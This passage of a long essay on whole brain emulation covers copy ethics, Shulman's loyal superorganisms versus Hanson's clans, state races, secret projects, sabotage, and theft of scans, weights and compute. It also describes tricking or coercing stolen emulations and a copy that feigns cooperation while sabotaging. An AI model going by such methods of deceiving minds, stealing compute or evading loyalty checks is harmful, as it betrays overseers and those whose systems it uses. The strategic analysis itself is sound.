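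One set of suitable values comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) and psychological continuity (overlapping chains of strong connections), rather than personal identity. His best-known example is a teletransporter that records a traveller's body, destroys it, and builds an exact replica elsewhere. If Parfit is right, the traveller need not settle whether the replica is really her, because it preserves everything worth caring about in survival.

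Parfit's Branch Line case is closer to an emulation's situation. The machine makes a replica without destroying the original, who then learns that he will soon die while the replica lives on. In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb summarise the lesson: the replica is not me, but I have just as much reason for special concern about it as about my own future self. A copy that starts at nine and ends at five is in a similar position. It shares its whole life up to nine o'clock with the template, and only the last eight hours are lost. Shulman borrows a comparison from Hanson's 1994 article, in which losing a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before is no worse than waking after a wild night with no memory of it.

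Some people already hold views like this. A writer on Cold Takes thinks that we are constantly being replaced by slightly different people. The idea feels right to him, though he admits that many would find it horrifying. *You Survive Teletransportation* argues that teletransportation differs in no relevant way from ordinary survival, and that we may have little self-interested reason to care about survival in general.

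People who reject Parfit's view could still accept deletion. Shulman gives the example of a soldier willing to die for her country. She might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies remained to take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good.

Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to want her copies to care about each other. Suppose Anna knows she will become two copies and cares equally about both. She does best if each copy also cares about the other, so she should want training that makes them do so, even if she doesn't care in this way about other copies of the person she was copied from.

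The philosophy index PhilPapers has surveyed professional philosophers on whether a person survives teletransportation. In 2009, 337 of 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward survival, 290 chose death, and 304 gave another answer, according to Preposterous Universe's *Who Are You?* In the 2020 survey, which covered many more departments, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. Among departments comparable with those of 2009, the share choosing survival stayed at 36%, while the share choosing death rose from 31% to 34%. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. For that question, 27.5% chose survival and 54% chose death.

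The answers on emulation suggest that many philosophers would refuse a scan that destroyed their brains. The teletransporter answers are a better guide to how they would feel about being copied once they were emulations. But as Shulman notes, that case has only one successor, so it doesn't show how people would regard copies that exist alongside them. Answering a survey is also much easier than accepting deletion every evening. Still, an owner might need only one highly skilled volunteer who sincerely accepted being copied and deleted.

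Owners could also ask copies for a smaller sacrifice. Computational Complexity (2016) describes Hanson's proposal that spurs should work briefly and then retire for a long time at low speed. If cost falls in proportion to speed, a retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed would cost a thousandth as much as one working at human speed, though its memories would still need storage.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that most people would not see emulations as human, and that humans would at first choose which brains to copy and control the circumstances in which the copies woke. He thinks a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect. Consent might not prevent this. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person, copied to meet demand, could become an enormous exploited underclass. Hanson replies that low wages would leave little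 profit in owning slaves, but he assumes a competitive market. The first owner would have no competitors, so it could keep the whole difference between what its copies produced and what they cost to run.

### How competition would favour such people

In Shulman's account, superorganisms would spread even if nobody set out to create them. Suppose an emulation's work sells for $20 an hour and the computer it runs on rents for $10. Owners would make more copies, pushing the rent up and the price of the work down until both reached, say, $12. A superorganism that got 30% more work out of the same computer would earn $15.60 and could afford to pay $14 in rent. If rents rose that high, an ordinary emulation earning $12 could not cover them. With competition this intense, even a modest advantage would be enough, and Shulman thinks superorganisms could come to make up most of the population. He adds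 that their tolerance of casualties could matter in a war between states.

This pressure depends on rivals competing for the same computers and customers. A first owner with no rival could employ whomever it liked, including emulations that insisted on holidays and pensions. In the early period, a superorganism would therefore form because an owner wanted one. Once a second owner arrived, refusing to create one would put an owner at a competitive disadvantage.

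### Hanson's reply

Hanson separates two arguments in Shulman's paper. The general one is that evolution leads to superorganisms because coordination brings huge gains, shared values make coordination easier, and sharing values takes little effort. Hanson thinks Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file, which could be stored in every part of a large system as easily as in one. He doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may also change, and detecting and correcting every divergence could take a lot of effort.

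He thinks history supports this. Values are more unified within one animal's brain than across its family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. If sharing values were easy at every scale, loyal groups should be larger than they are. He also observes that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, as when two generals who both want to win the same war send their armies to the same bridge.

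Overcoming Bias offers three objections to the more specific argument about emulations. The most serious is that if every worker is a brief copy of one central emulation, most of what the workers learn is lost when the copies end, as with Hanson's copied plumbers. The emulation with the best average performance across many tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist. Shulman's snapshots help when everyone needs the same background, but they don't combine what a thousand chemists learned from a thousand different experiments.

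Another objection is that genetic and cultural evolution have already been making people loyal to teams for a long time. Making human minds much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Hanson gives no evidence of what would be lost, and the trials Shulman describes would be one way to find out.

The last objection is that older institutions, such as property rights and trade, can supply most of the gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, yet these institutions kept most of them working without devotion to a common cause. Emulations could do better, because a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists. It would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Owners would have to choose people who would keep to such a deal peacefully, which is a much weaker requirement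 than complete loyalty to a group. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, and Hanson thinks that applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

Several of Shulman's claims hold up fairly well despite this. Peak-state copying still raises output on short, separate tasks, although contracts may be enough to make it work. His claim about mass training trials also holds up. In a note added to his post, Hanson accepts that at some efficient scale of training, all the workers in a range of jobs will be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that these copies will find it somewhat easier to coordinate. Loyalty tests and reversion remain useful for jobs where trust matters more than experience, such as guarding a server or auditing accounts.

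Shulman's argument is strongest in cases where contracts offer the least protection. A court can punish an employee who breaches a contract, but it can do little about a copy that has fled to a hostile state with everything the template knew. An owner would therefore want copies that did not wish to sell such secrets.

Shulman's larger prediction, that superorganisms would dominate the whole emulation economy and perhaps unite into a world order, is much less certain. Hanson thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours. But for its lead to matter, a first owner needs more work from each computer and a staff that will not defect, and copying could plausibly provide both without a perfectly unified world. The loss of learning is a bigger problem for the owner, because one of the main uses of its workforce would be research, where experience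 accumulates over years. It may be sensible to use short-lived copies for routine and sensitive work, and long-lived, carefully watched specialists for research.

### Shared blind spots

A team of different people has the advantage that its members are less likely to all make the same mistake. Suppose that three engineers each miss 10% of the dangerous flaws in a design, and that their mistakes are independent. All three will miss the same flaw only one time in a thousand. If they are replaced with three copies of one engineer who also misses 10%, and half of her misses are flaws she never learned to notice, the copies will all overlook about 5% of the flaws, fifty times as many as the mixed team. Adding another thousand copies would hardly change this figure.

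Giving the copies different instructions, data or training would help somewhat by making them less alike. But the owner would also be less sure that they all remained as loyal as the template it tested.

The same problem affects security. Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action, so that an outsider would have to deceive or bribe both. If both are fresh copies of one template, a story that convinces one will probably convince the other. An enemy who stole the template could use the same kind of tests the owner used to find a loyal employee, trying thousands of approaches on private copies until one worked, and then use it against every guard at once. A mixed staff would have more members with weaknesses, but an attacker would have to find a different weakness for each person.

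### Clans in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's account of how copies would live together lies between a superorganism and an ordinary labour market. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan. In his scenario, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members are about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions are today. On Overcoming Bias, he predicted that a few clans would dominate each occupation, much as a few firms dominate each product category.

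Hanson agrees with Shulman that copies of one person would cooperate unusually well. He expects members of a clan of copies to trust one another more than people now trust their families or identical twins. The clan would manage finances, accept legal liability, bargain over labour and act in politics for its members, and it would try to stop them from arguing or competing with one another. Hanson also agrees that short-lived copies would do most of the work. He expects emulations to see the end of such a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

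In Hanson's scenario, most emulations work in firms beside members of other clans, a clan being all the copies of one person, and give much of their energy to their jobs, teams and associates. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he expects employers to copy especially successful teams whole. This would keep much of the benefit of copying, because the copied team would already know how to work together, and it would avoid some of the blind spots that copies of one person share. He thinks team members would tend to be similar in features such as age but would draw on different sources of information and ways of thinking.

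Divided loyalties would also cause problems. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and thinks firms would need strong policies against it. An auditor may go easy on a manager who is a copy of himself, and experts from the same clan may defend each other's mistakes.

Many rivals keep his clans in check, whereas the first owner of emulation would probably have scanned only one or two people. It could not build a varied team from their copies, and almost its entire workforce might belong to a single clan. Those workers might trust one another more than they trusted the owner, and if they came to resent their treatment, they would probably all resent it for the same reasons. The owner would need to know whether its copies were loyal to it or only to each other, which is harder to test than honesty about money.

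## Would states race for emulation, and could they do it in secret?

A workforce of copies can give its owner a decisive advantage only while rivals have nothing similar, and how long that lasts depends partly on how hard other states are trying to develop emulation. The economist James Miller's short essay *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) describes how a race might begin.

Miller expected the first emulation to be slow and extremely expensive. More computing power can make up for poor software, so a group with enough money could get a crude emulation working long before a cheap one was possible. He imagined a group spending $300 million to rent off-peak computers for about a thousand hours, which might give it the use of $3 billion worth of machines. Its emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. The emulation would be commercially useless, but its makers would be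 famous, and anyone could predict from the falling price of computing that cheap emulations would follow. Miller suspected that governments would then put trillions of dollars into their own Manhattan Projects, years before emulations had much effect on the economy.

The 2026 estimates put running time at $40,000 an hour, so a thousand hours would cost $40 million, much less than Miller allowed. But the scan would cost billions, so a rich enthusiast could afford the demonstration only if someone else had already paid for a scan.

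Miller worried most about the American and Chinese militaries, which might face a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that everyone go slowly enough to make emulations safe, yet each might do better by rushing, whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to win and the American military could take its time, but China's growth rate made him doubt it.

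*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligent AI is a trust dilemma instead. The difference is in how a state ranks the outcomes, as these illustrative scores show (higher is better for the state).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are careful | 3 | 4 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 4 | 3 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 |
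| It is careful and its rival rushes | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, but in a trust dilemma, it does best by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful too. Inspections and reassurance may therefore be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma over AI because a race could lead to a great-power war, loss of control over the AI, or damage to liberal democracy, all of which would harm the winner too.

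Their argument probably applies less well to emulation. A rushed emulation might well be confused or mentally ill, but most of the harm would fall on the emulation and the project that funded it. Rushing would then be less dangerous for the world but more tempting for a state, which makes Miller's version of the problem the more likely one.

### Is a race inevitable?

Hanson replied to Miller that there need not be a race to win. Every new technology benefits some people more than others, so people can describe any of them as a war, and the war becomes real once a substantial group believes in it. He expected firms and countries to adopt emulation to cut costs, as they do other technologies, and to depend on one another as they do now. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are good only for fighting. He added that governments have justified many wasteful projects by the need to win some technological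 race.

The essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, from Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same, and all developed countries have electricity today. The comparison applies only to technologies about as important as electricity, though, and it is disputed whether emulation is one of them.

Shulman thought that governments would see much more at stake. If emulations were about to put most people out of work and upset the military balance, no American or Chinese president who understood this would leave them to a private firm. He also expected that states that could safely disarm all others would tend to do so. He thought the alternative to treaties backed by inspection was trusting the leading developer's motives, and he preferred the treaties.

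Hanson is right that a large technology does not have to cause a race, but on his account one frightened government may be enough to start one. He conceded that a group could make the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap, become enormously wealthy, and turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage if it believed itself at war. Others with good reason to expect this might have to behave the same way. A government that has seen one working emulation, and doesn't know how many more its rival is running, could easily think it has good reason.

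### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple model of how much competitors in a race would neglect safety. They designed it for AI but say that it can apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

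The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. Full precautions take one point off a team's score. A skilled team can often take full precautions and still win when µ is large, but when µ is small, almost any team can win by taking enough risks.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety from 100% to 99% raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

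If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows it is unlikely to win safely. In equilibrium (where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice), each sets its safety at half its capability, and the average risk of disaster is 33%.

Now suppose that both teams know everything, and that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader took full precautions, the weaker team could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader would respond by lowering its own, and so on, until the leader's safety was 0.3. The weaker team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins with a 70% risk of disaster. The average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities is 42%.

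The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks for two teams.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Halving enmity cuts the risk nearly in half when µ is 2. More competitors can greatly increase the risk. With five teams, µ of 2 and enmity of 1, it is 60% even if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing a rival's capability as well as one's own can add to the danger, but it can also make the teams safer when skill matters little and enmity is low.

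Some of this fits emulation quite well. Because of the cost, there would probably be few teams, and they might be hostile states that feared what the others would do with a lead. But cutting corners may not speed a project up much. A project could skip its tests on mice and scan a human brain, but if it had overlooked an important molecule, it would have destroyed the brain and spent billions on a useless file. Success depends heavily on data, equipment and skill, which corresponds to a high µ and a lower risk.

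The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone, whereas a failed emulation mainly harms the project that made it. The danger to others comes later, when an owner under pressure puts thousands of copies in charge of weapons or laboratories before testing their loyalty. The owner would make that choice repeatedly and could slow down if its lead looked safe.

### How long past leads lasted

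In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when different countries acquired several strategically important technologies. Some of the dates are as follows.

| Technology | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | France, 1965 |
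| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | China, 2003 |

The leader's main rival usually caught up within a few years, and sometimes much sooner. Yuri Gagarin reached space only 23 days before Alan Shepard. The third country took far longer, from five years for the fusion bomb to 42 years for human spaceflight. The first state to have emulation might therefore have a short lead over one great power and a much longer one over everyone else.

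These dates don't reflect differences in quality. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the Soviet Union didn't test the more powerful two-stage design until 1955. Similarly, a rival's first emulation might be a generic one that still had to learn a profession, while the leader already had emulations trained as engineers.

Bostrom thinks that globalisation and better surveillance may shorten such gaps but not eliminate them. If two projects take different approaches and only one works, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch what the leader is doing. In 2008, Hanson doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because he could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain.

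A lead of a few months to a few years therefore seems a reasonable guess if the rival has a serious project of its own. A rival starting from nothing would need longer, because it would have to build a scanning plant, test its methods on animals and then spend perhaps a year on the human scan. It could save much of that time by stealing the result.

### Who is paying for the work now

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to emulation itself, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. The 2026 LessWrong analysis of emulation estimates that spending specifically on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

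Governments pay for much of the wider brain research. The United States began its BRAIN Initiative in 2013, the European Union funded the Human Brain Project from 2013 to 2023, and China has a national brain project. Their main purposes are to understand the brain, treat its diseases and improve computing. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, backed a project called MICrONS that mapped the wiring in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, in the hope of improving machine learning. This spending would give a state a head start if it later decided to build emulations, but it is weak evidence that any state is racing to do so now, though a secret programme would not appear in a published budget.

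Private money may be starting to matter more. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation from investors including Jeff Bezos, Lux Capital and Alphabet's venture arm, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). The amount raised is more than ten years of spending on emulation at the current rate.

Flourish wants to use principles from the brain's wiring to design AI that runs on 50 watts or less and keeps learning after training. This would be de novo AI, not a copy of anyone's brain. Still, according to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, the company is buying electron microscopes and expects a full analogue of the human brain to take seven to ten years. It had shown no results when it raised its funding. If it did discover how the brain learns, it would have solved the problem that currently looks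 likely to delay emulation the longest, while working on something else.

### What a project could hide

Little was known about Flourish before *Wired* wrote about it that month, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026). So a company can raise a large sum and assemble a team without attracting much attention. But Flourish's founder publicly invited computational neuroscientists to join on the day its funding round closed.

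A large secret project would have more trouble recruiting, because there are so few specialists. If fifty of the 500 stopped publishing and moved to the same city, their colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

The microscopes would also be hard to hide. Finishing a human scan in one year would take about 16,000 of them, and according to the LessWrong analysis, makers produce only a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. A project that bought 300 a year and used each one from the day it arrived would need about ten years to complete the scan. A state with its own optics industry could build them faster and more discreetly, but it would still need a very large number of lasers and cameras.

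The laboratory that prepares the tissue would be less conspicuous. For a one-year scan, it would process about 6,500 blocks of brain tissue at a time, which would fill perhaps ten to twenty rooms. With one or two thousand workers, it could pass for a medical research centre. From the 1970s, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat hid a much larger programme in this way, developing biological weapons at institutes that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one institute, defected in 1989.

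A building with 20,000 to 40,000 advanced chips needs a large electricity supply and cooling equipment that satellites can see. But AI companies already run clusters of this size, so a state could explain the building as an AI data center. An outsider could not tell from the building whether the chips were running a language model or a brain emulation.

Animal experiments would probably give the clearest warning. If university researchers publish a working mouse emulation, every government will know that a human emulation may follow. A state could keep its own mouse experiments secret, but it could save money by leaving fly and mouse emulation to researchers who publish their results, and hiding only its work on humans.

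How long this secrecy could last depends on which part of the technology is finished last. If it is neuroscience, a few dozen people could find the missing rule and use it without building anything new. They might keep it secret for months, or perhaps a year or two. If it is scanning, rivals would probably notice the scanning plant during construction, though they might not learn its purpose or how close it was to completion.

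Hanson expected enough news of progress to leak to keep leads small. Shulman replied that armed forces have kept many secrets for long periods when the people involved supported the aim. He thought the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, and that it did better against Germany. An emulation project could eventually staff itself with copies it had tested for loyalty, but until the first emulation worked, when it would have the most to hide, it would have to rely on ordinary people.

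A private firm would have to hide from its own government as well, because Shulman expected any state that found out to take over the technology. He suggested that such a firm could fund itself by having fast emulations write music, games and books, and selling these online through an existing company without saying who had made them. This could work if emulations were cheap to run, but few novels would cover the cost at $40,000 an hour.

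In the racing model, rivals who don't know one another's progress have less reason to cut corners, which seems to favor secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. Partial secrecy might be worse than either full secrecy or openness. A government that sees thousands of microscopes delivered to a rival's closed site, but no publications from it, will probably assume that the rival is ahead.

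### Sabotage and pre-emption

A government that thinks it is losing could gamble on an unsafe version of the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when the rivalry is only moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state will not take this gamble unless it catches up with the leader. A trailing government could also try to stop the leader. A commenter in *seq rerun billion dollar bots*, a later online discussion of Miller's essay, imagined a nuclear power that believes, rightly or wrongly, that a hostile country is about to build an AI capable of very rapid self-improvement. The nuclear power might launch a nuclear attack to prevent this, even at the risk of a world war.

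In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is about AI rather than emulation, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that this threat could deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligent AI. They argue that a state close to gaining it should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

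Critics doubt that governments could tell in time how close a rival was, or agree on what counts as going too far. A nuclear-armed country might also retaliate for an attack on its data centres. Katzke and Futerman also believe that AI is militarily important, but they count war between great powers among the main dangers of racing and conclude that states should cooperate to control the technology.

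The damage from an attack on an emulation project would depend a lot on when it came. During the scan, the project would have one preserved brain, cut into more than a million pieces, and a fire or a contaminated chemical could ruin a year's work. Sabotage might even go undetected, because an emulation built from slightly damaged data would behave much like one built on mistaken science. Once the scan was complete, the owner could store copies of it in many places. Bombing data centres would then reduce the number of emulations the owner could run, perhaps for years, but it could still run more later.

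If the last requirement for emulation is a discovery in neuroscience, a rival state may never have a useful target to bomb. The scans would be in several institutions, the computers would be doing other work, and the discovery might fit in a short document. The rival would learn of the discovery late, and would face a nuclear-armed state that could rebuild whatever it lost.

Governments also have less reason to attack when emulations are expensive. Few would risk a nuclear war to stop a rival from getting the labour of a hundred engineers. They might accept much more risk to stop a workforce of ten million, but they could not easily tell from outside which one the rival was about to get. A government with an agent inside the project would usually find it safer and more useful to copy the data than to destroy it.

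## Could the scans and software be kept from thieves and imitators?

An agent inside an emulation project could steal several things, some far more useful to a rival than others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out, for example, that a scan and the emulation software are useless without each other.

| What leaks | What a rival gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
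| A scan | One person's wiring, and perhaps her skills | Software that can run it, and computers |
| The emulation software | Years of neuroscience | A scan, and computers |
| A trained template and the software | A working specialist | Computers, and the specialist's cooperation |
| Staff knowledge | The methods that worked and the ones that failed | Data, equipment, engineers and computers |
| The news that emulation works | A reason to spend heavily | Nearly everything |

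A stolen scan would stay useful for years, because a rival could store it for a decade and run it once its own neuron models worked. The thief would have to take the finished wiring map, because the raw images are too large to move. Electron microscope images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex fill about 1.4 petabytes, and a whole human brain has more than a million cubic millimetres.

Stealing the software saves more time, though a rival with no scan of its own would still have to make one.

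Staff knowledge is the hardest to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent problem at AI companies for the American research organisation RAND. Their report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, finds no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. If neuroscience is the last part of emulation to mature, the missing rule for how synapses change could be similarly valuable and easy to leak.

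Such an idea is little use to a state without the means to apply it. Soviet spies had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949, partly because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A state that learned the synapse rule would face a similar delay if it had no scans and few chips, but it could catch up within weeks if it already had scans and enough chips.

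A leak revealing only that emulation works would shorten the lead less than any other leak, but it would also be the hardest for an owner to stop, because outsiders will wonder who is doing the work once emulations are designing products or weapons.

If the owner sells its emulations' services, a customer could imitate them without stealing anything, by collecting their answers and training a de novo AI to produce similar ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this kind of model extraction among 44 routes by which AI secrets can escape. The imitation would probably be good at common tasks, where there are many examples to train on, but poor at original research, where there are few.

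### Moving a mind over a network

Suppose a template fills 4 petabytes (3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits), slightly more than the 3.5 petabytes of memory in the 2026 estimate. Moving it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days. The table shows how the time changes with compression and faster connections.

| Size of template | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s | 100 gigabits/s |
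|---|---|---|---|
| 4 petabytes | 370 days | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| Compressed tenfold | 37 days | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| Compressed a thousandfold | 9 hours | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |

A slow theft gives the owner time to notice. If a guard stops a 37-day transfer on the tenth day, the thief has 27% of a brain, which is probably too little to do even that share of an engineer's work, whereas a thief interrupted while copying documents could still use the ones already copied. But the thief could spread the brain transfer over a year at one gigabit per second, which might be hard to spot in the traffic of a large data centre.

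*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) also treats size as an advantage for the defender. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and for leading models they took up terabytes. RAND considered them easier to protect than the model's design, which an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere. A 4-petabyte template would be hundreds or thousands of times larger than such a model.

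Compressing the template would remove much of this protection. The thousandfold compression that would let an owner run 20,000 copies instead of 20 would also let a thief steal the template in under an hour. If cheaper computers made the larger workforce possible instead, the template could stay at full size and would take longer to steal.

Someone inside the building could copy the template onto drives instead of sending it over the network. The largest solid-state drives on sale in 2025 held 120 terabytes or more, so about 34 of them could store the template, and they would fit in a suitcase. If each drive recorded three gigabytes per second, a thief could fill them simultaneously in about 11 hours. It would be harder to connect 34 drives to a guarded machine without arousing suspicion.

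A thief who has the template also needs computers to run it. Stolen AI weights are useful almost at once because they are cheap to run. RAND put the computing cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). But few thieves could afford to run a stolen emulation at $40,000 an hour.

### Would a stolen mind work for the thief?

Unlike a language model, an emulated engineer may be devoted to her employer. If the employer selected and tested her for loyalty, a stolen copy might refuse to work for anyone else, or pretend to cooperate and do bad work.

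The thief's simplest option is to lie to the stolen copy. The copy expects to wake in a virtual office, read its instructions and start work. If the thief imitates the office, the copy may never learn that anything has changed. The owner could train its emulations to demand a digitally signed order at the start of each shift. But an emulation, like a person, cannot check a modern digital signature in its head, and the thief controls the software that would check it. The thief also controls the date the copy sees, so the copy might accept an old order with a real signature. Secret phrases are somewhat better protection, though a copy that remembers one could be tricked into revealing it.

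Restarts make every trick more likely to work eventually, because a copy that sees through one attempt cannot warn the next copy. If a story fools the copy only 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. At one hour each, those attempts would cost $12 million, far less than a scan. The thief could then save the copy that believed the story and use it as a new template. But the attempts might not be independent. If the copy always asks about something only her real colleagues know, the same story could fail every time.

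The thief could also use threats or pain, or alter the model to imitate the effect of drugs. These methods would be monstrous if emulations can suffer. They also might not produce good research, because a frightened scientist can hide a mistake in a long calculation. The thief could give several copies the same problem and compare their answers, but copies of one loyal person might all hide the error in the same place. Programming is easier to extort than research because the thief can test a program by running it.

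Encryption would protect a template in storage unless the thief also got the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the emulation to run it. The owner could use chips that store the key and decrypt data only internally, so that files taken elsewhere would be useless. An expert with long physical access to the chips might still extract the key. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without ever decrypting it, but it typically makes programs at least thousands of times slower, which rules it out for a mind that already needs 20,000 chips.

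A thief might therefore be able to make a stolen copy work against its owner, but this is uncertain. A careful thief would also want the software, to emulate its own volunteers. In the meantime, it could question the stolen copy about the owner's plans.

### Theft of computing time

A thief who already has emulations may want to steal time on other people's computers to run them. Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of emulation depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal, and looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in it.

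Theft of this kind already happens on a small scale. The Economist (2026) reports that crypto-jacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, rose by about 20% during 2025. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that each dollar the criminals made cost their victims about $53 in computing.

Emulation would make stolen computers much more valuable, since they could run more workers, including more hackers. Suppose an attacker starts with 1% of the world's AI computing power, and its emulated hackers steal enough to double that share every month. After six months it would have 64%. A state that owned half of the world's chips would have no lasting advantage over one that was better at breaking into them. The state with more chips might even feel pressure to attack first, before it lost them.

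Growth like this would probably run into physical limits. An owner who noticed the theft could cut the power, unless they would lose too much by doing so, and a government could send police or soldiers to the building. The 2026 estimate assumes chips that exchange data about ten thousand times per second of brain time, so thousands of hijacked office computers in different cities could not run one emulation together. The thief would have to seize a whole AI data centre, and its customers would complain within minutes. But if twenty chips were enough for an emulation, small thefts in many places could let the thief run a large number of emulations.

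Eckersley and Sandberg also think that open emulation research makes the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They point to some arguments that security is achievable, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

The effects of publishing emulation software would depend on computer security. If computers are secure, publication lets several countries start at about the same time, so none gets a long lead, and it lets outsiders look for flaws in the code. Each country can run only as many emulations as its own computers allow. If computers are insecure, publication gives the software to people who could not have developed it, and they can steal the computing power to run it.

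Openness would not make the countries equal, because few could afford the chips. A first owner that wanted to dominate would also have no reason to publish. Openness is more relevant to the universities and charities that pay for much of the early work, because they can decide what to publish before any state takes over.

### Could a project stay sealed?

A project could try to keep all its research secret until it had a working human emulation. Some opponents of emulation research argue this would almost certainly fail. They expect progress to be gradual, with scans becoming cheaper and sharper and models of cells more accurate, while some features of the brain remain hard to study for years. Long before anyone could emulate a person, the project would have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of a single neuron's behaviour over days or a working piece of cortex.

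These intermediate results would be valuable to AI companies, which already have the computers and staff to build on them. A company could enlarge a model of mouse cortex and train it as a de novo AI, even if the result resembled neither a mouse nor a person. The opponents conclude that research toward emulation does more harm than good unless it succeeds completely.

The project would find it hard not to produce something others could use. It could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would need to test small pieces before building the whole, and would probably use machine learning to fill gaps in the data. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* gives examples that count against copying a brain without understanding it. Even if such copying worked, the tools for copying a whole brain would also copy a small part of one. The project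 could leave out the slow changes that allow learning, but its emulation would then have little advantage over a language model.

People would take some of these methods to new jobs. Other methods would leak merely because outsiders learned that an approach worked and tried it themselves.

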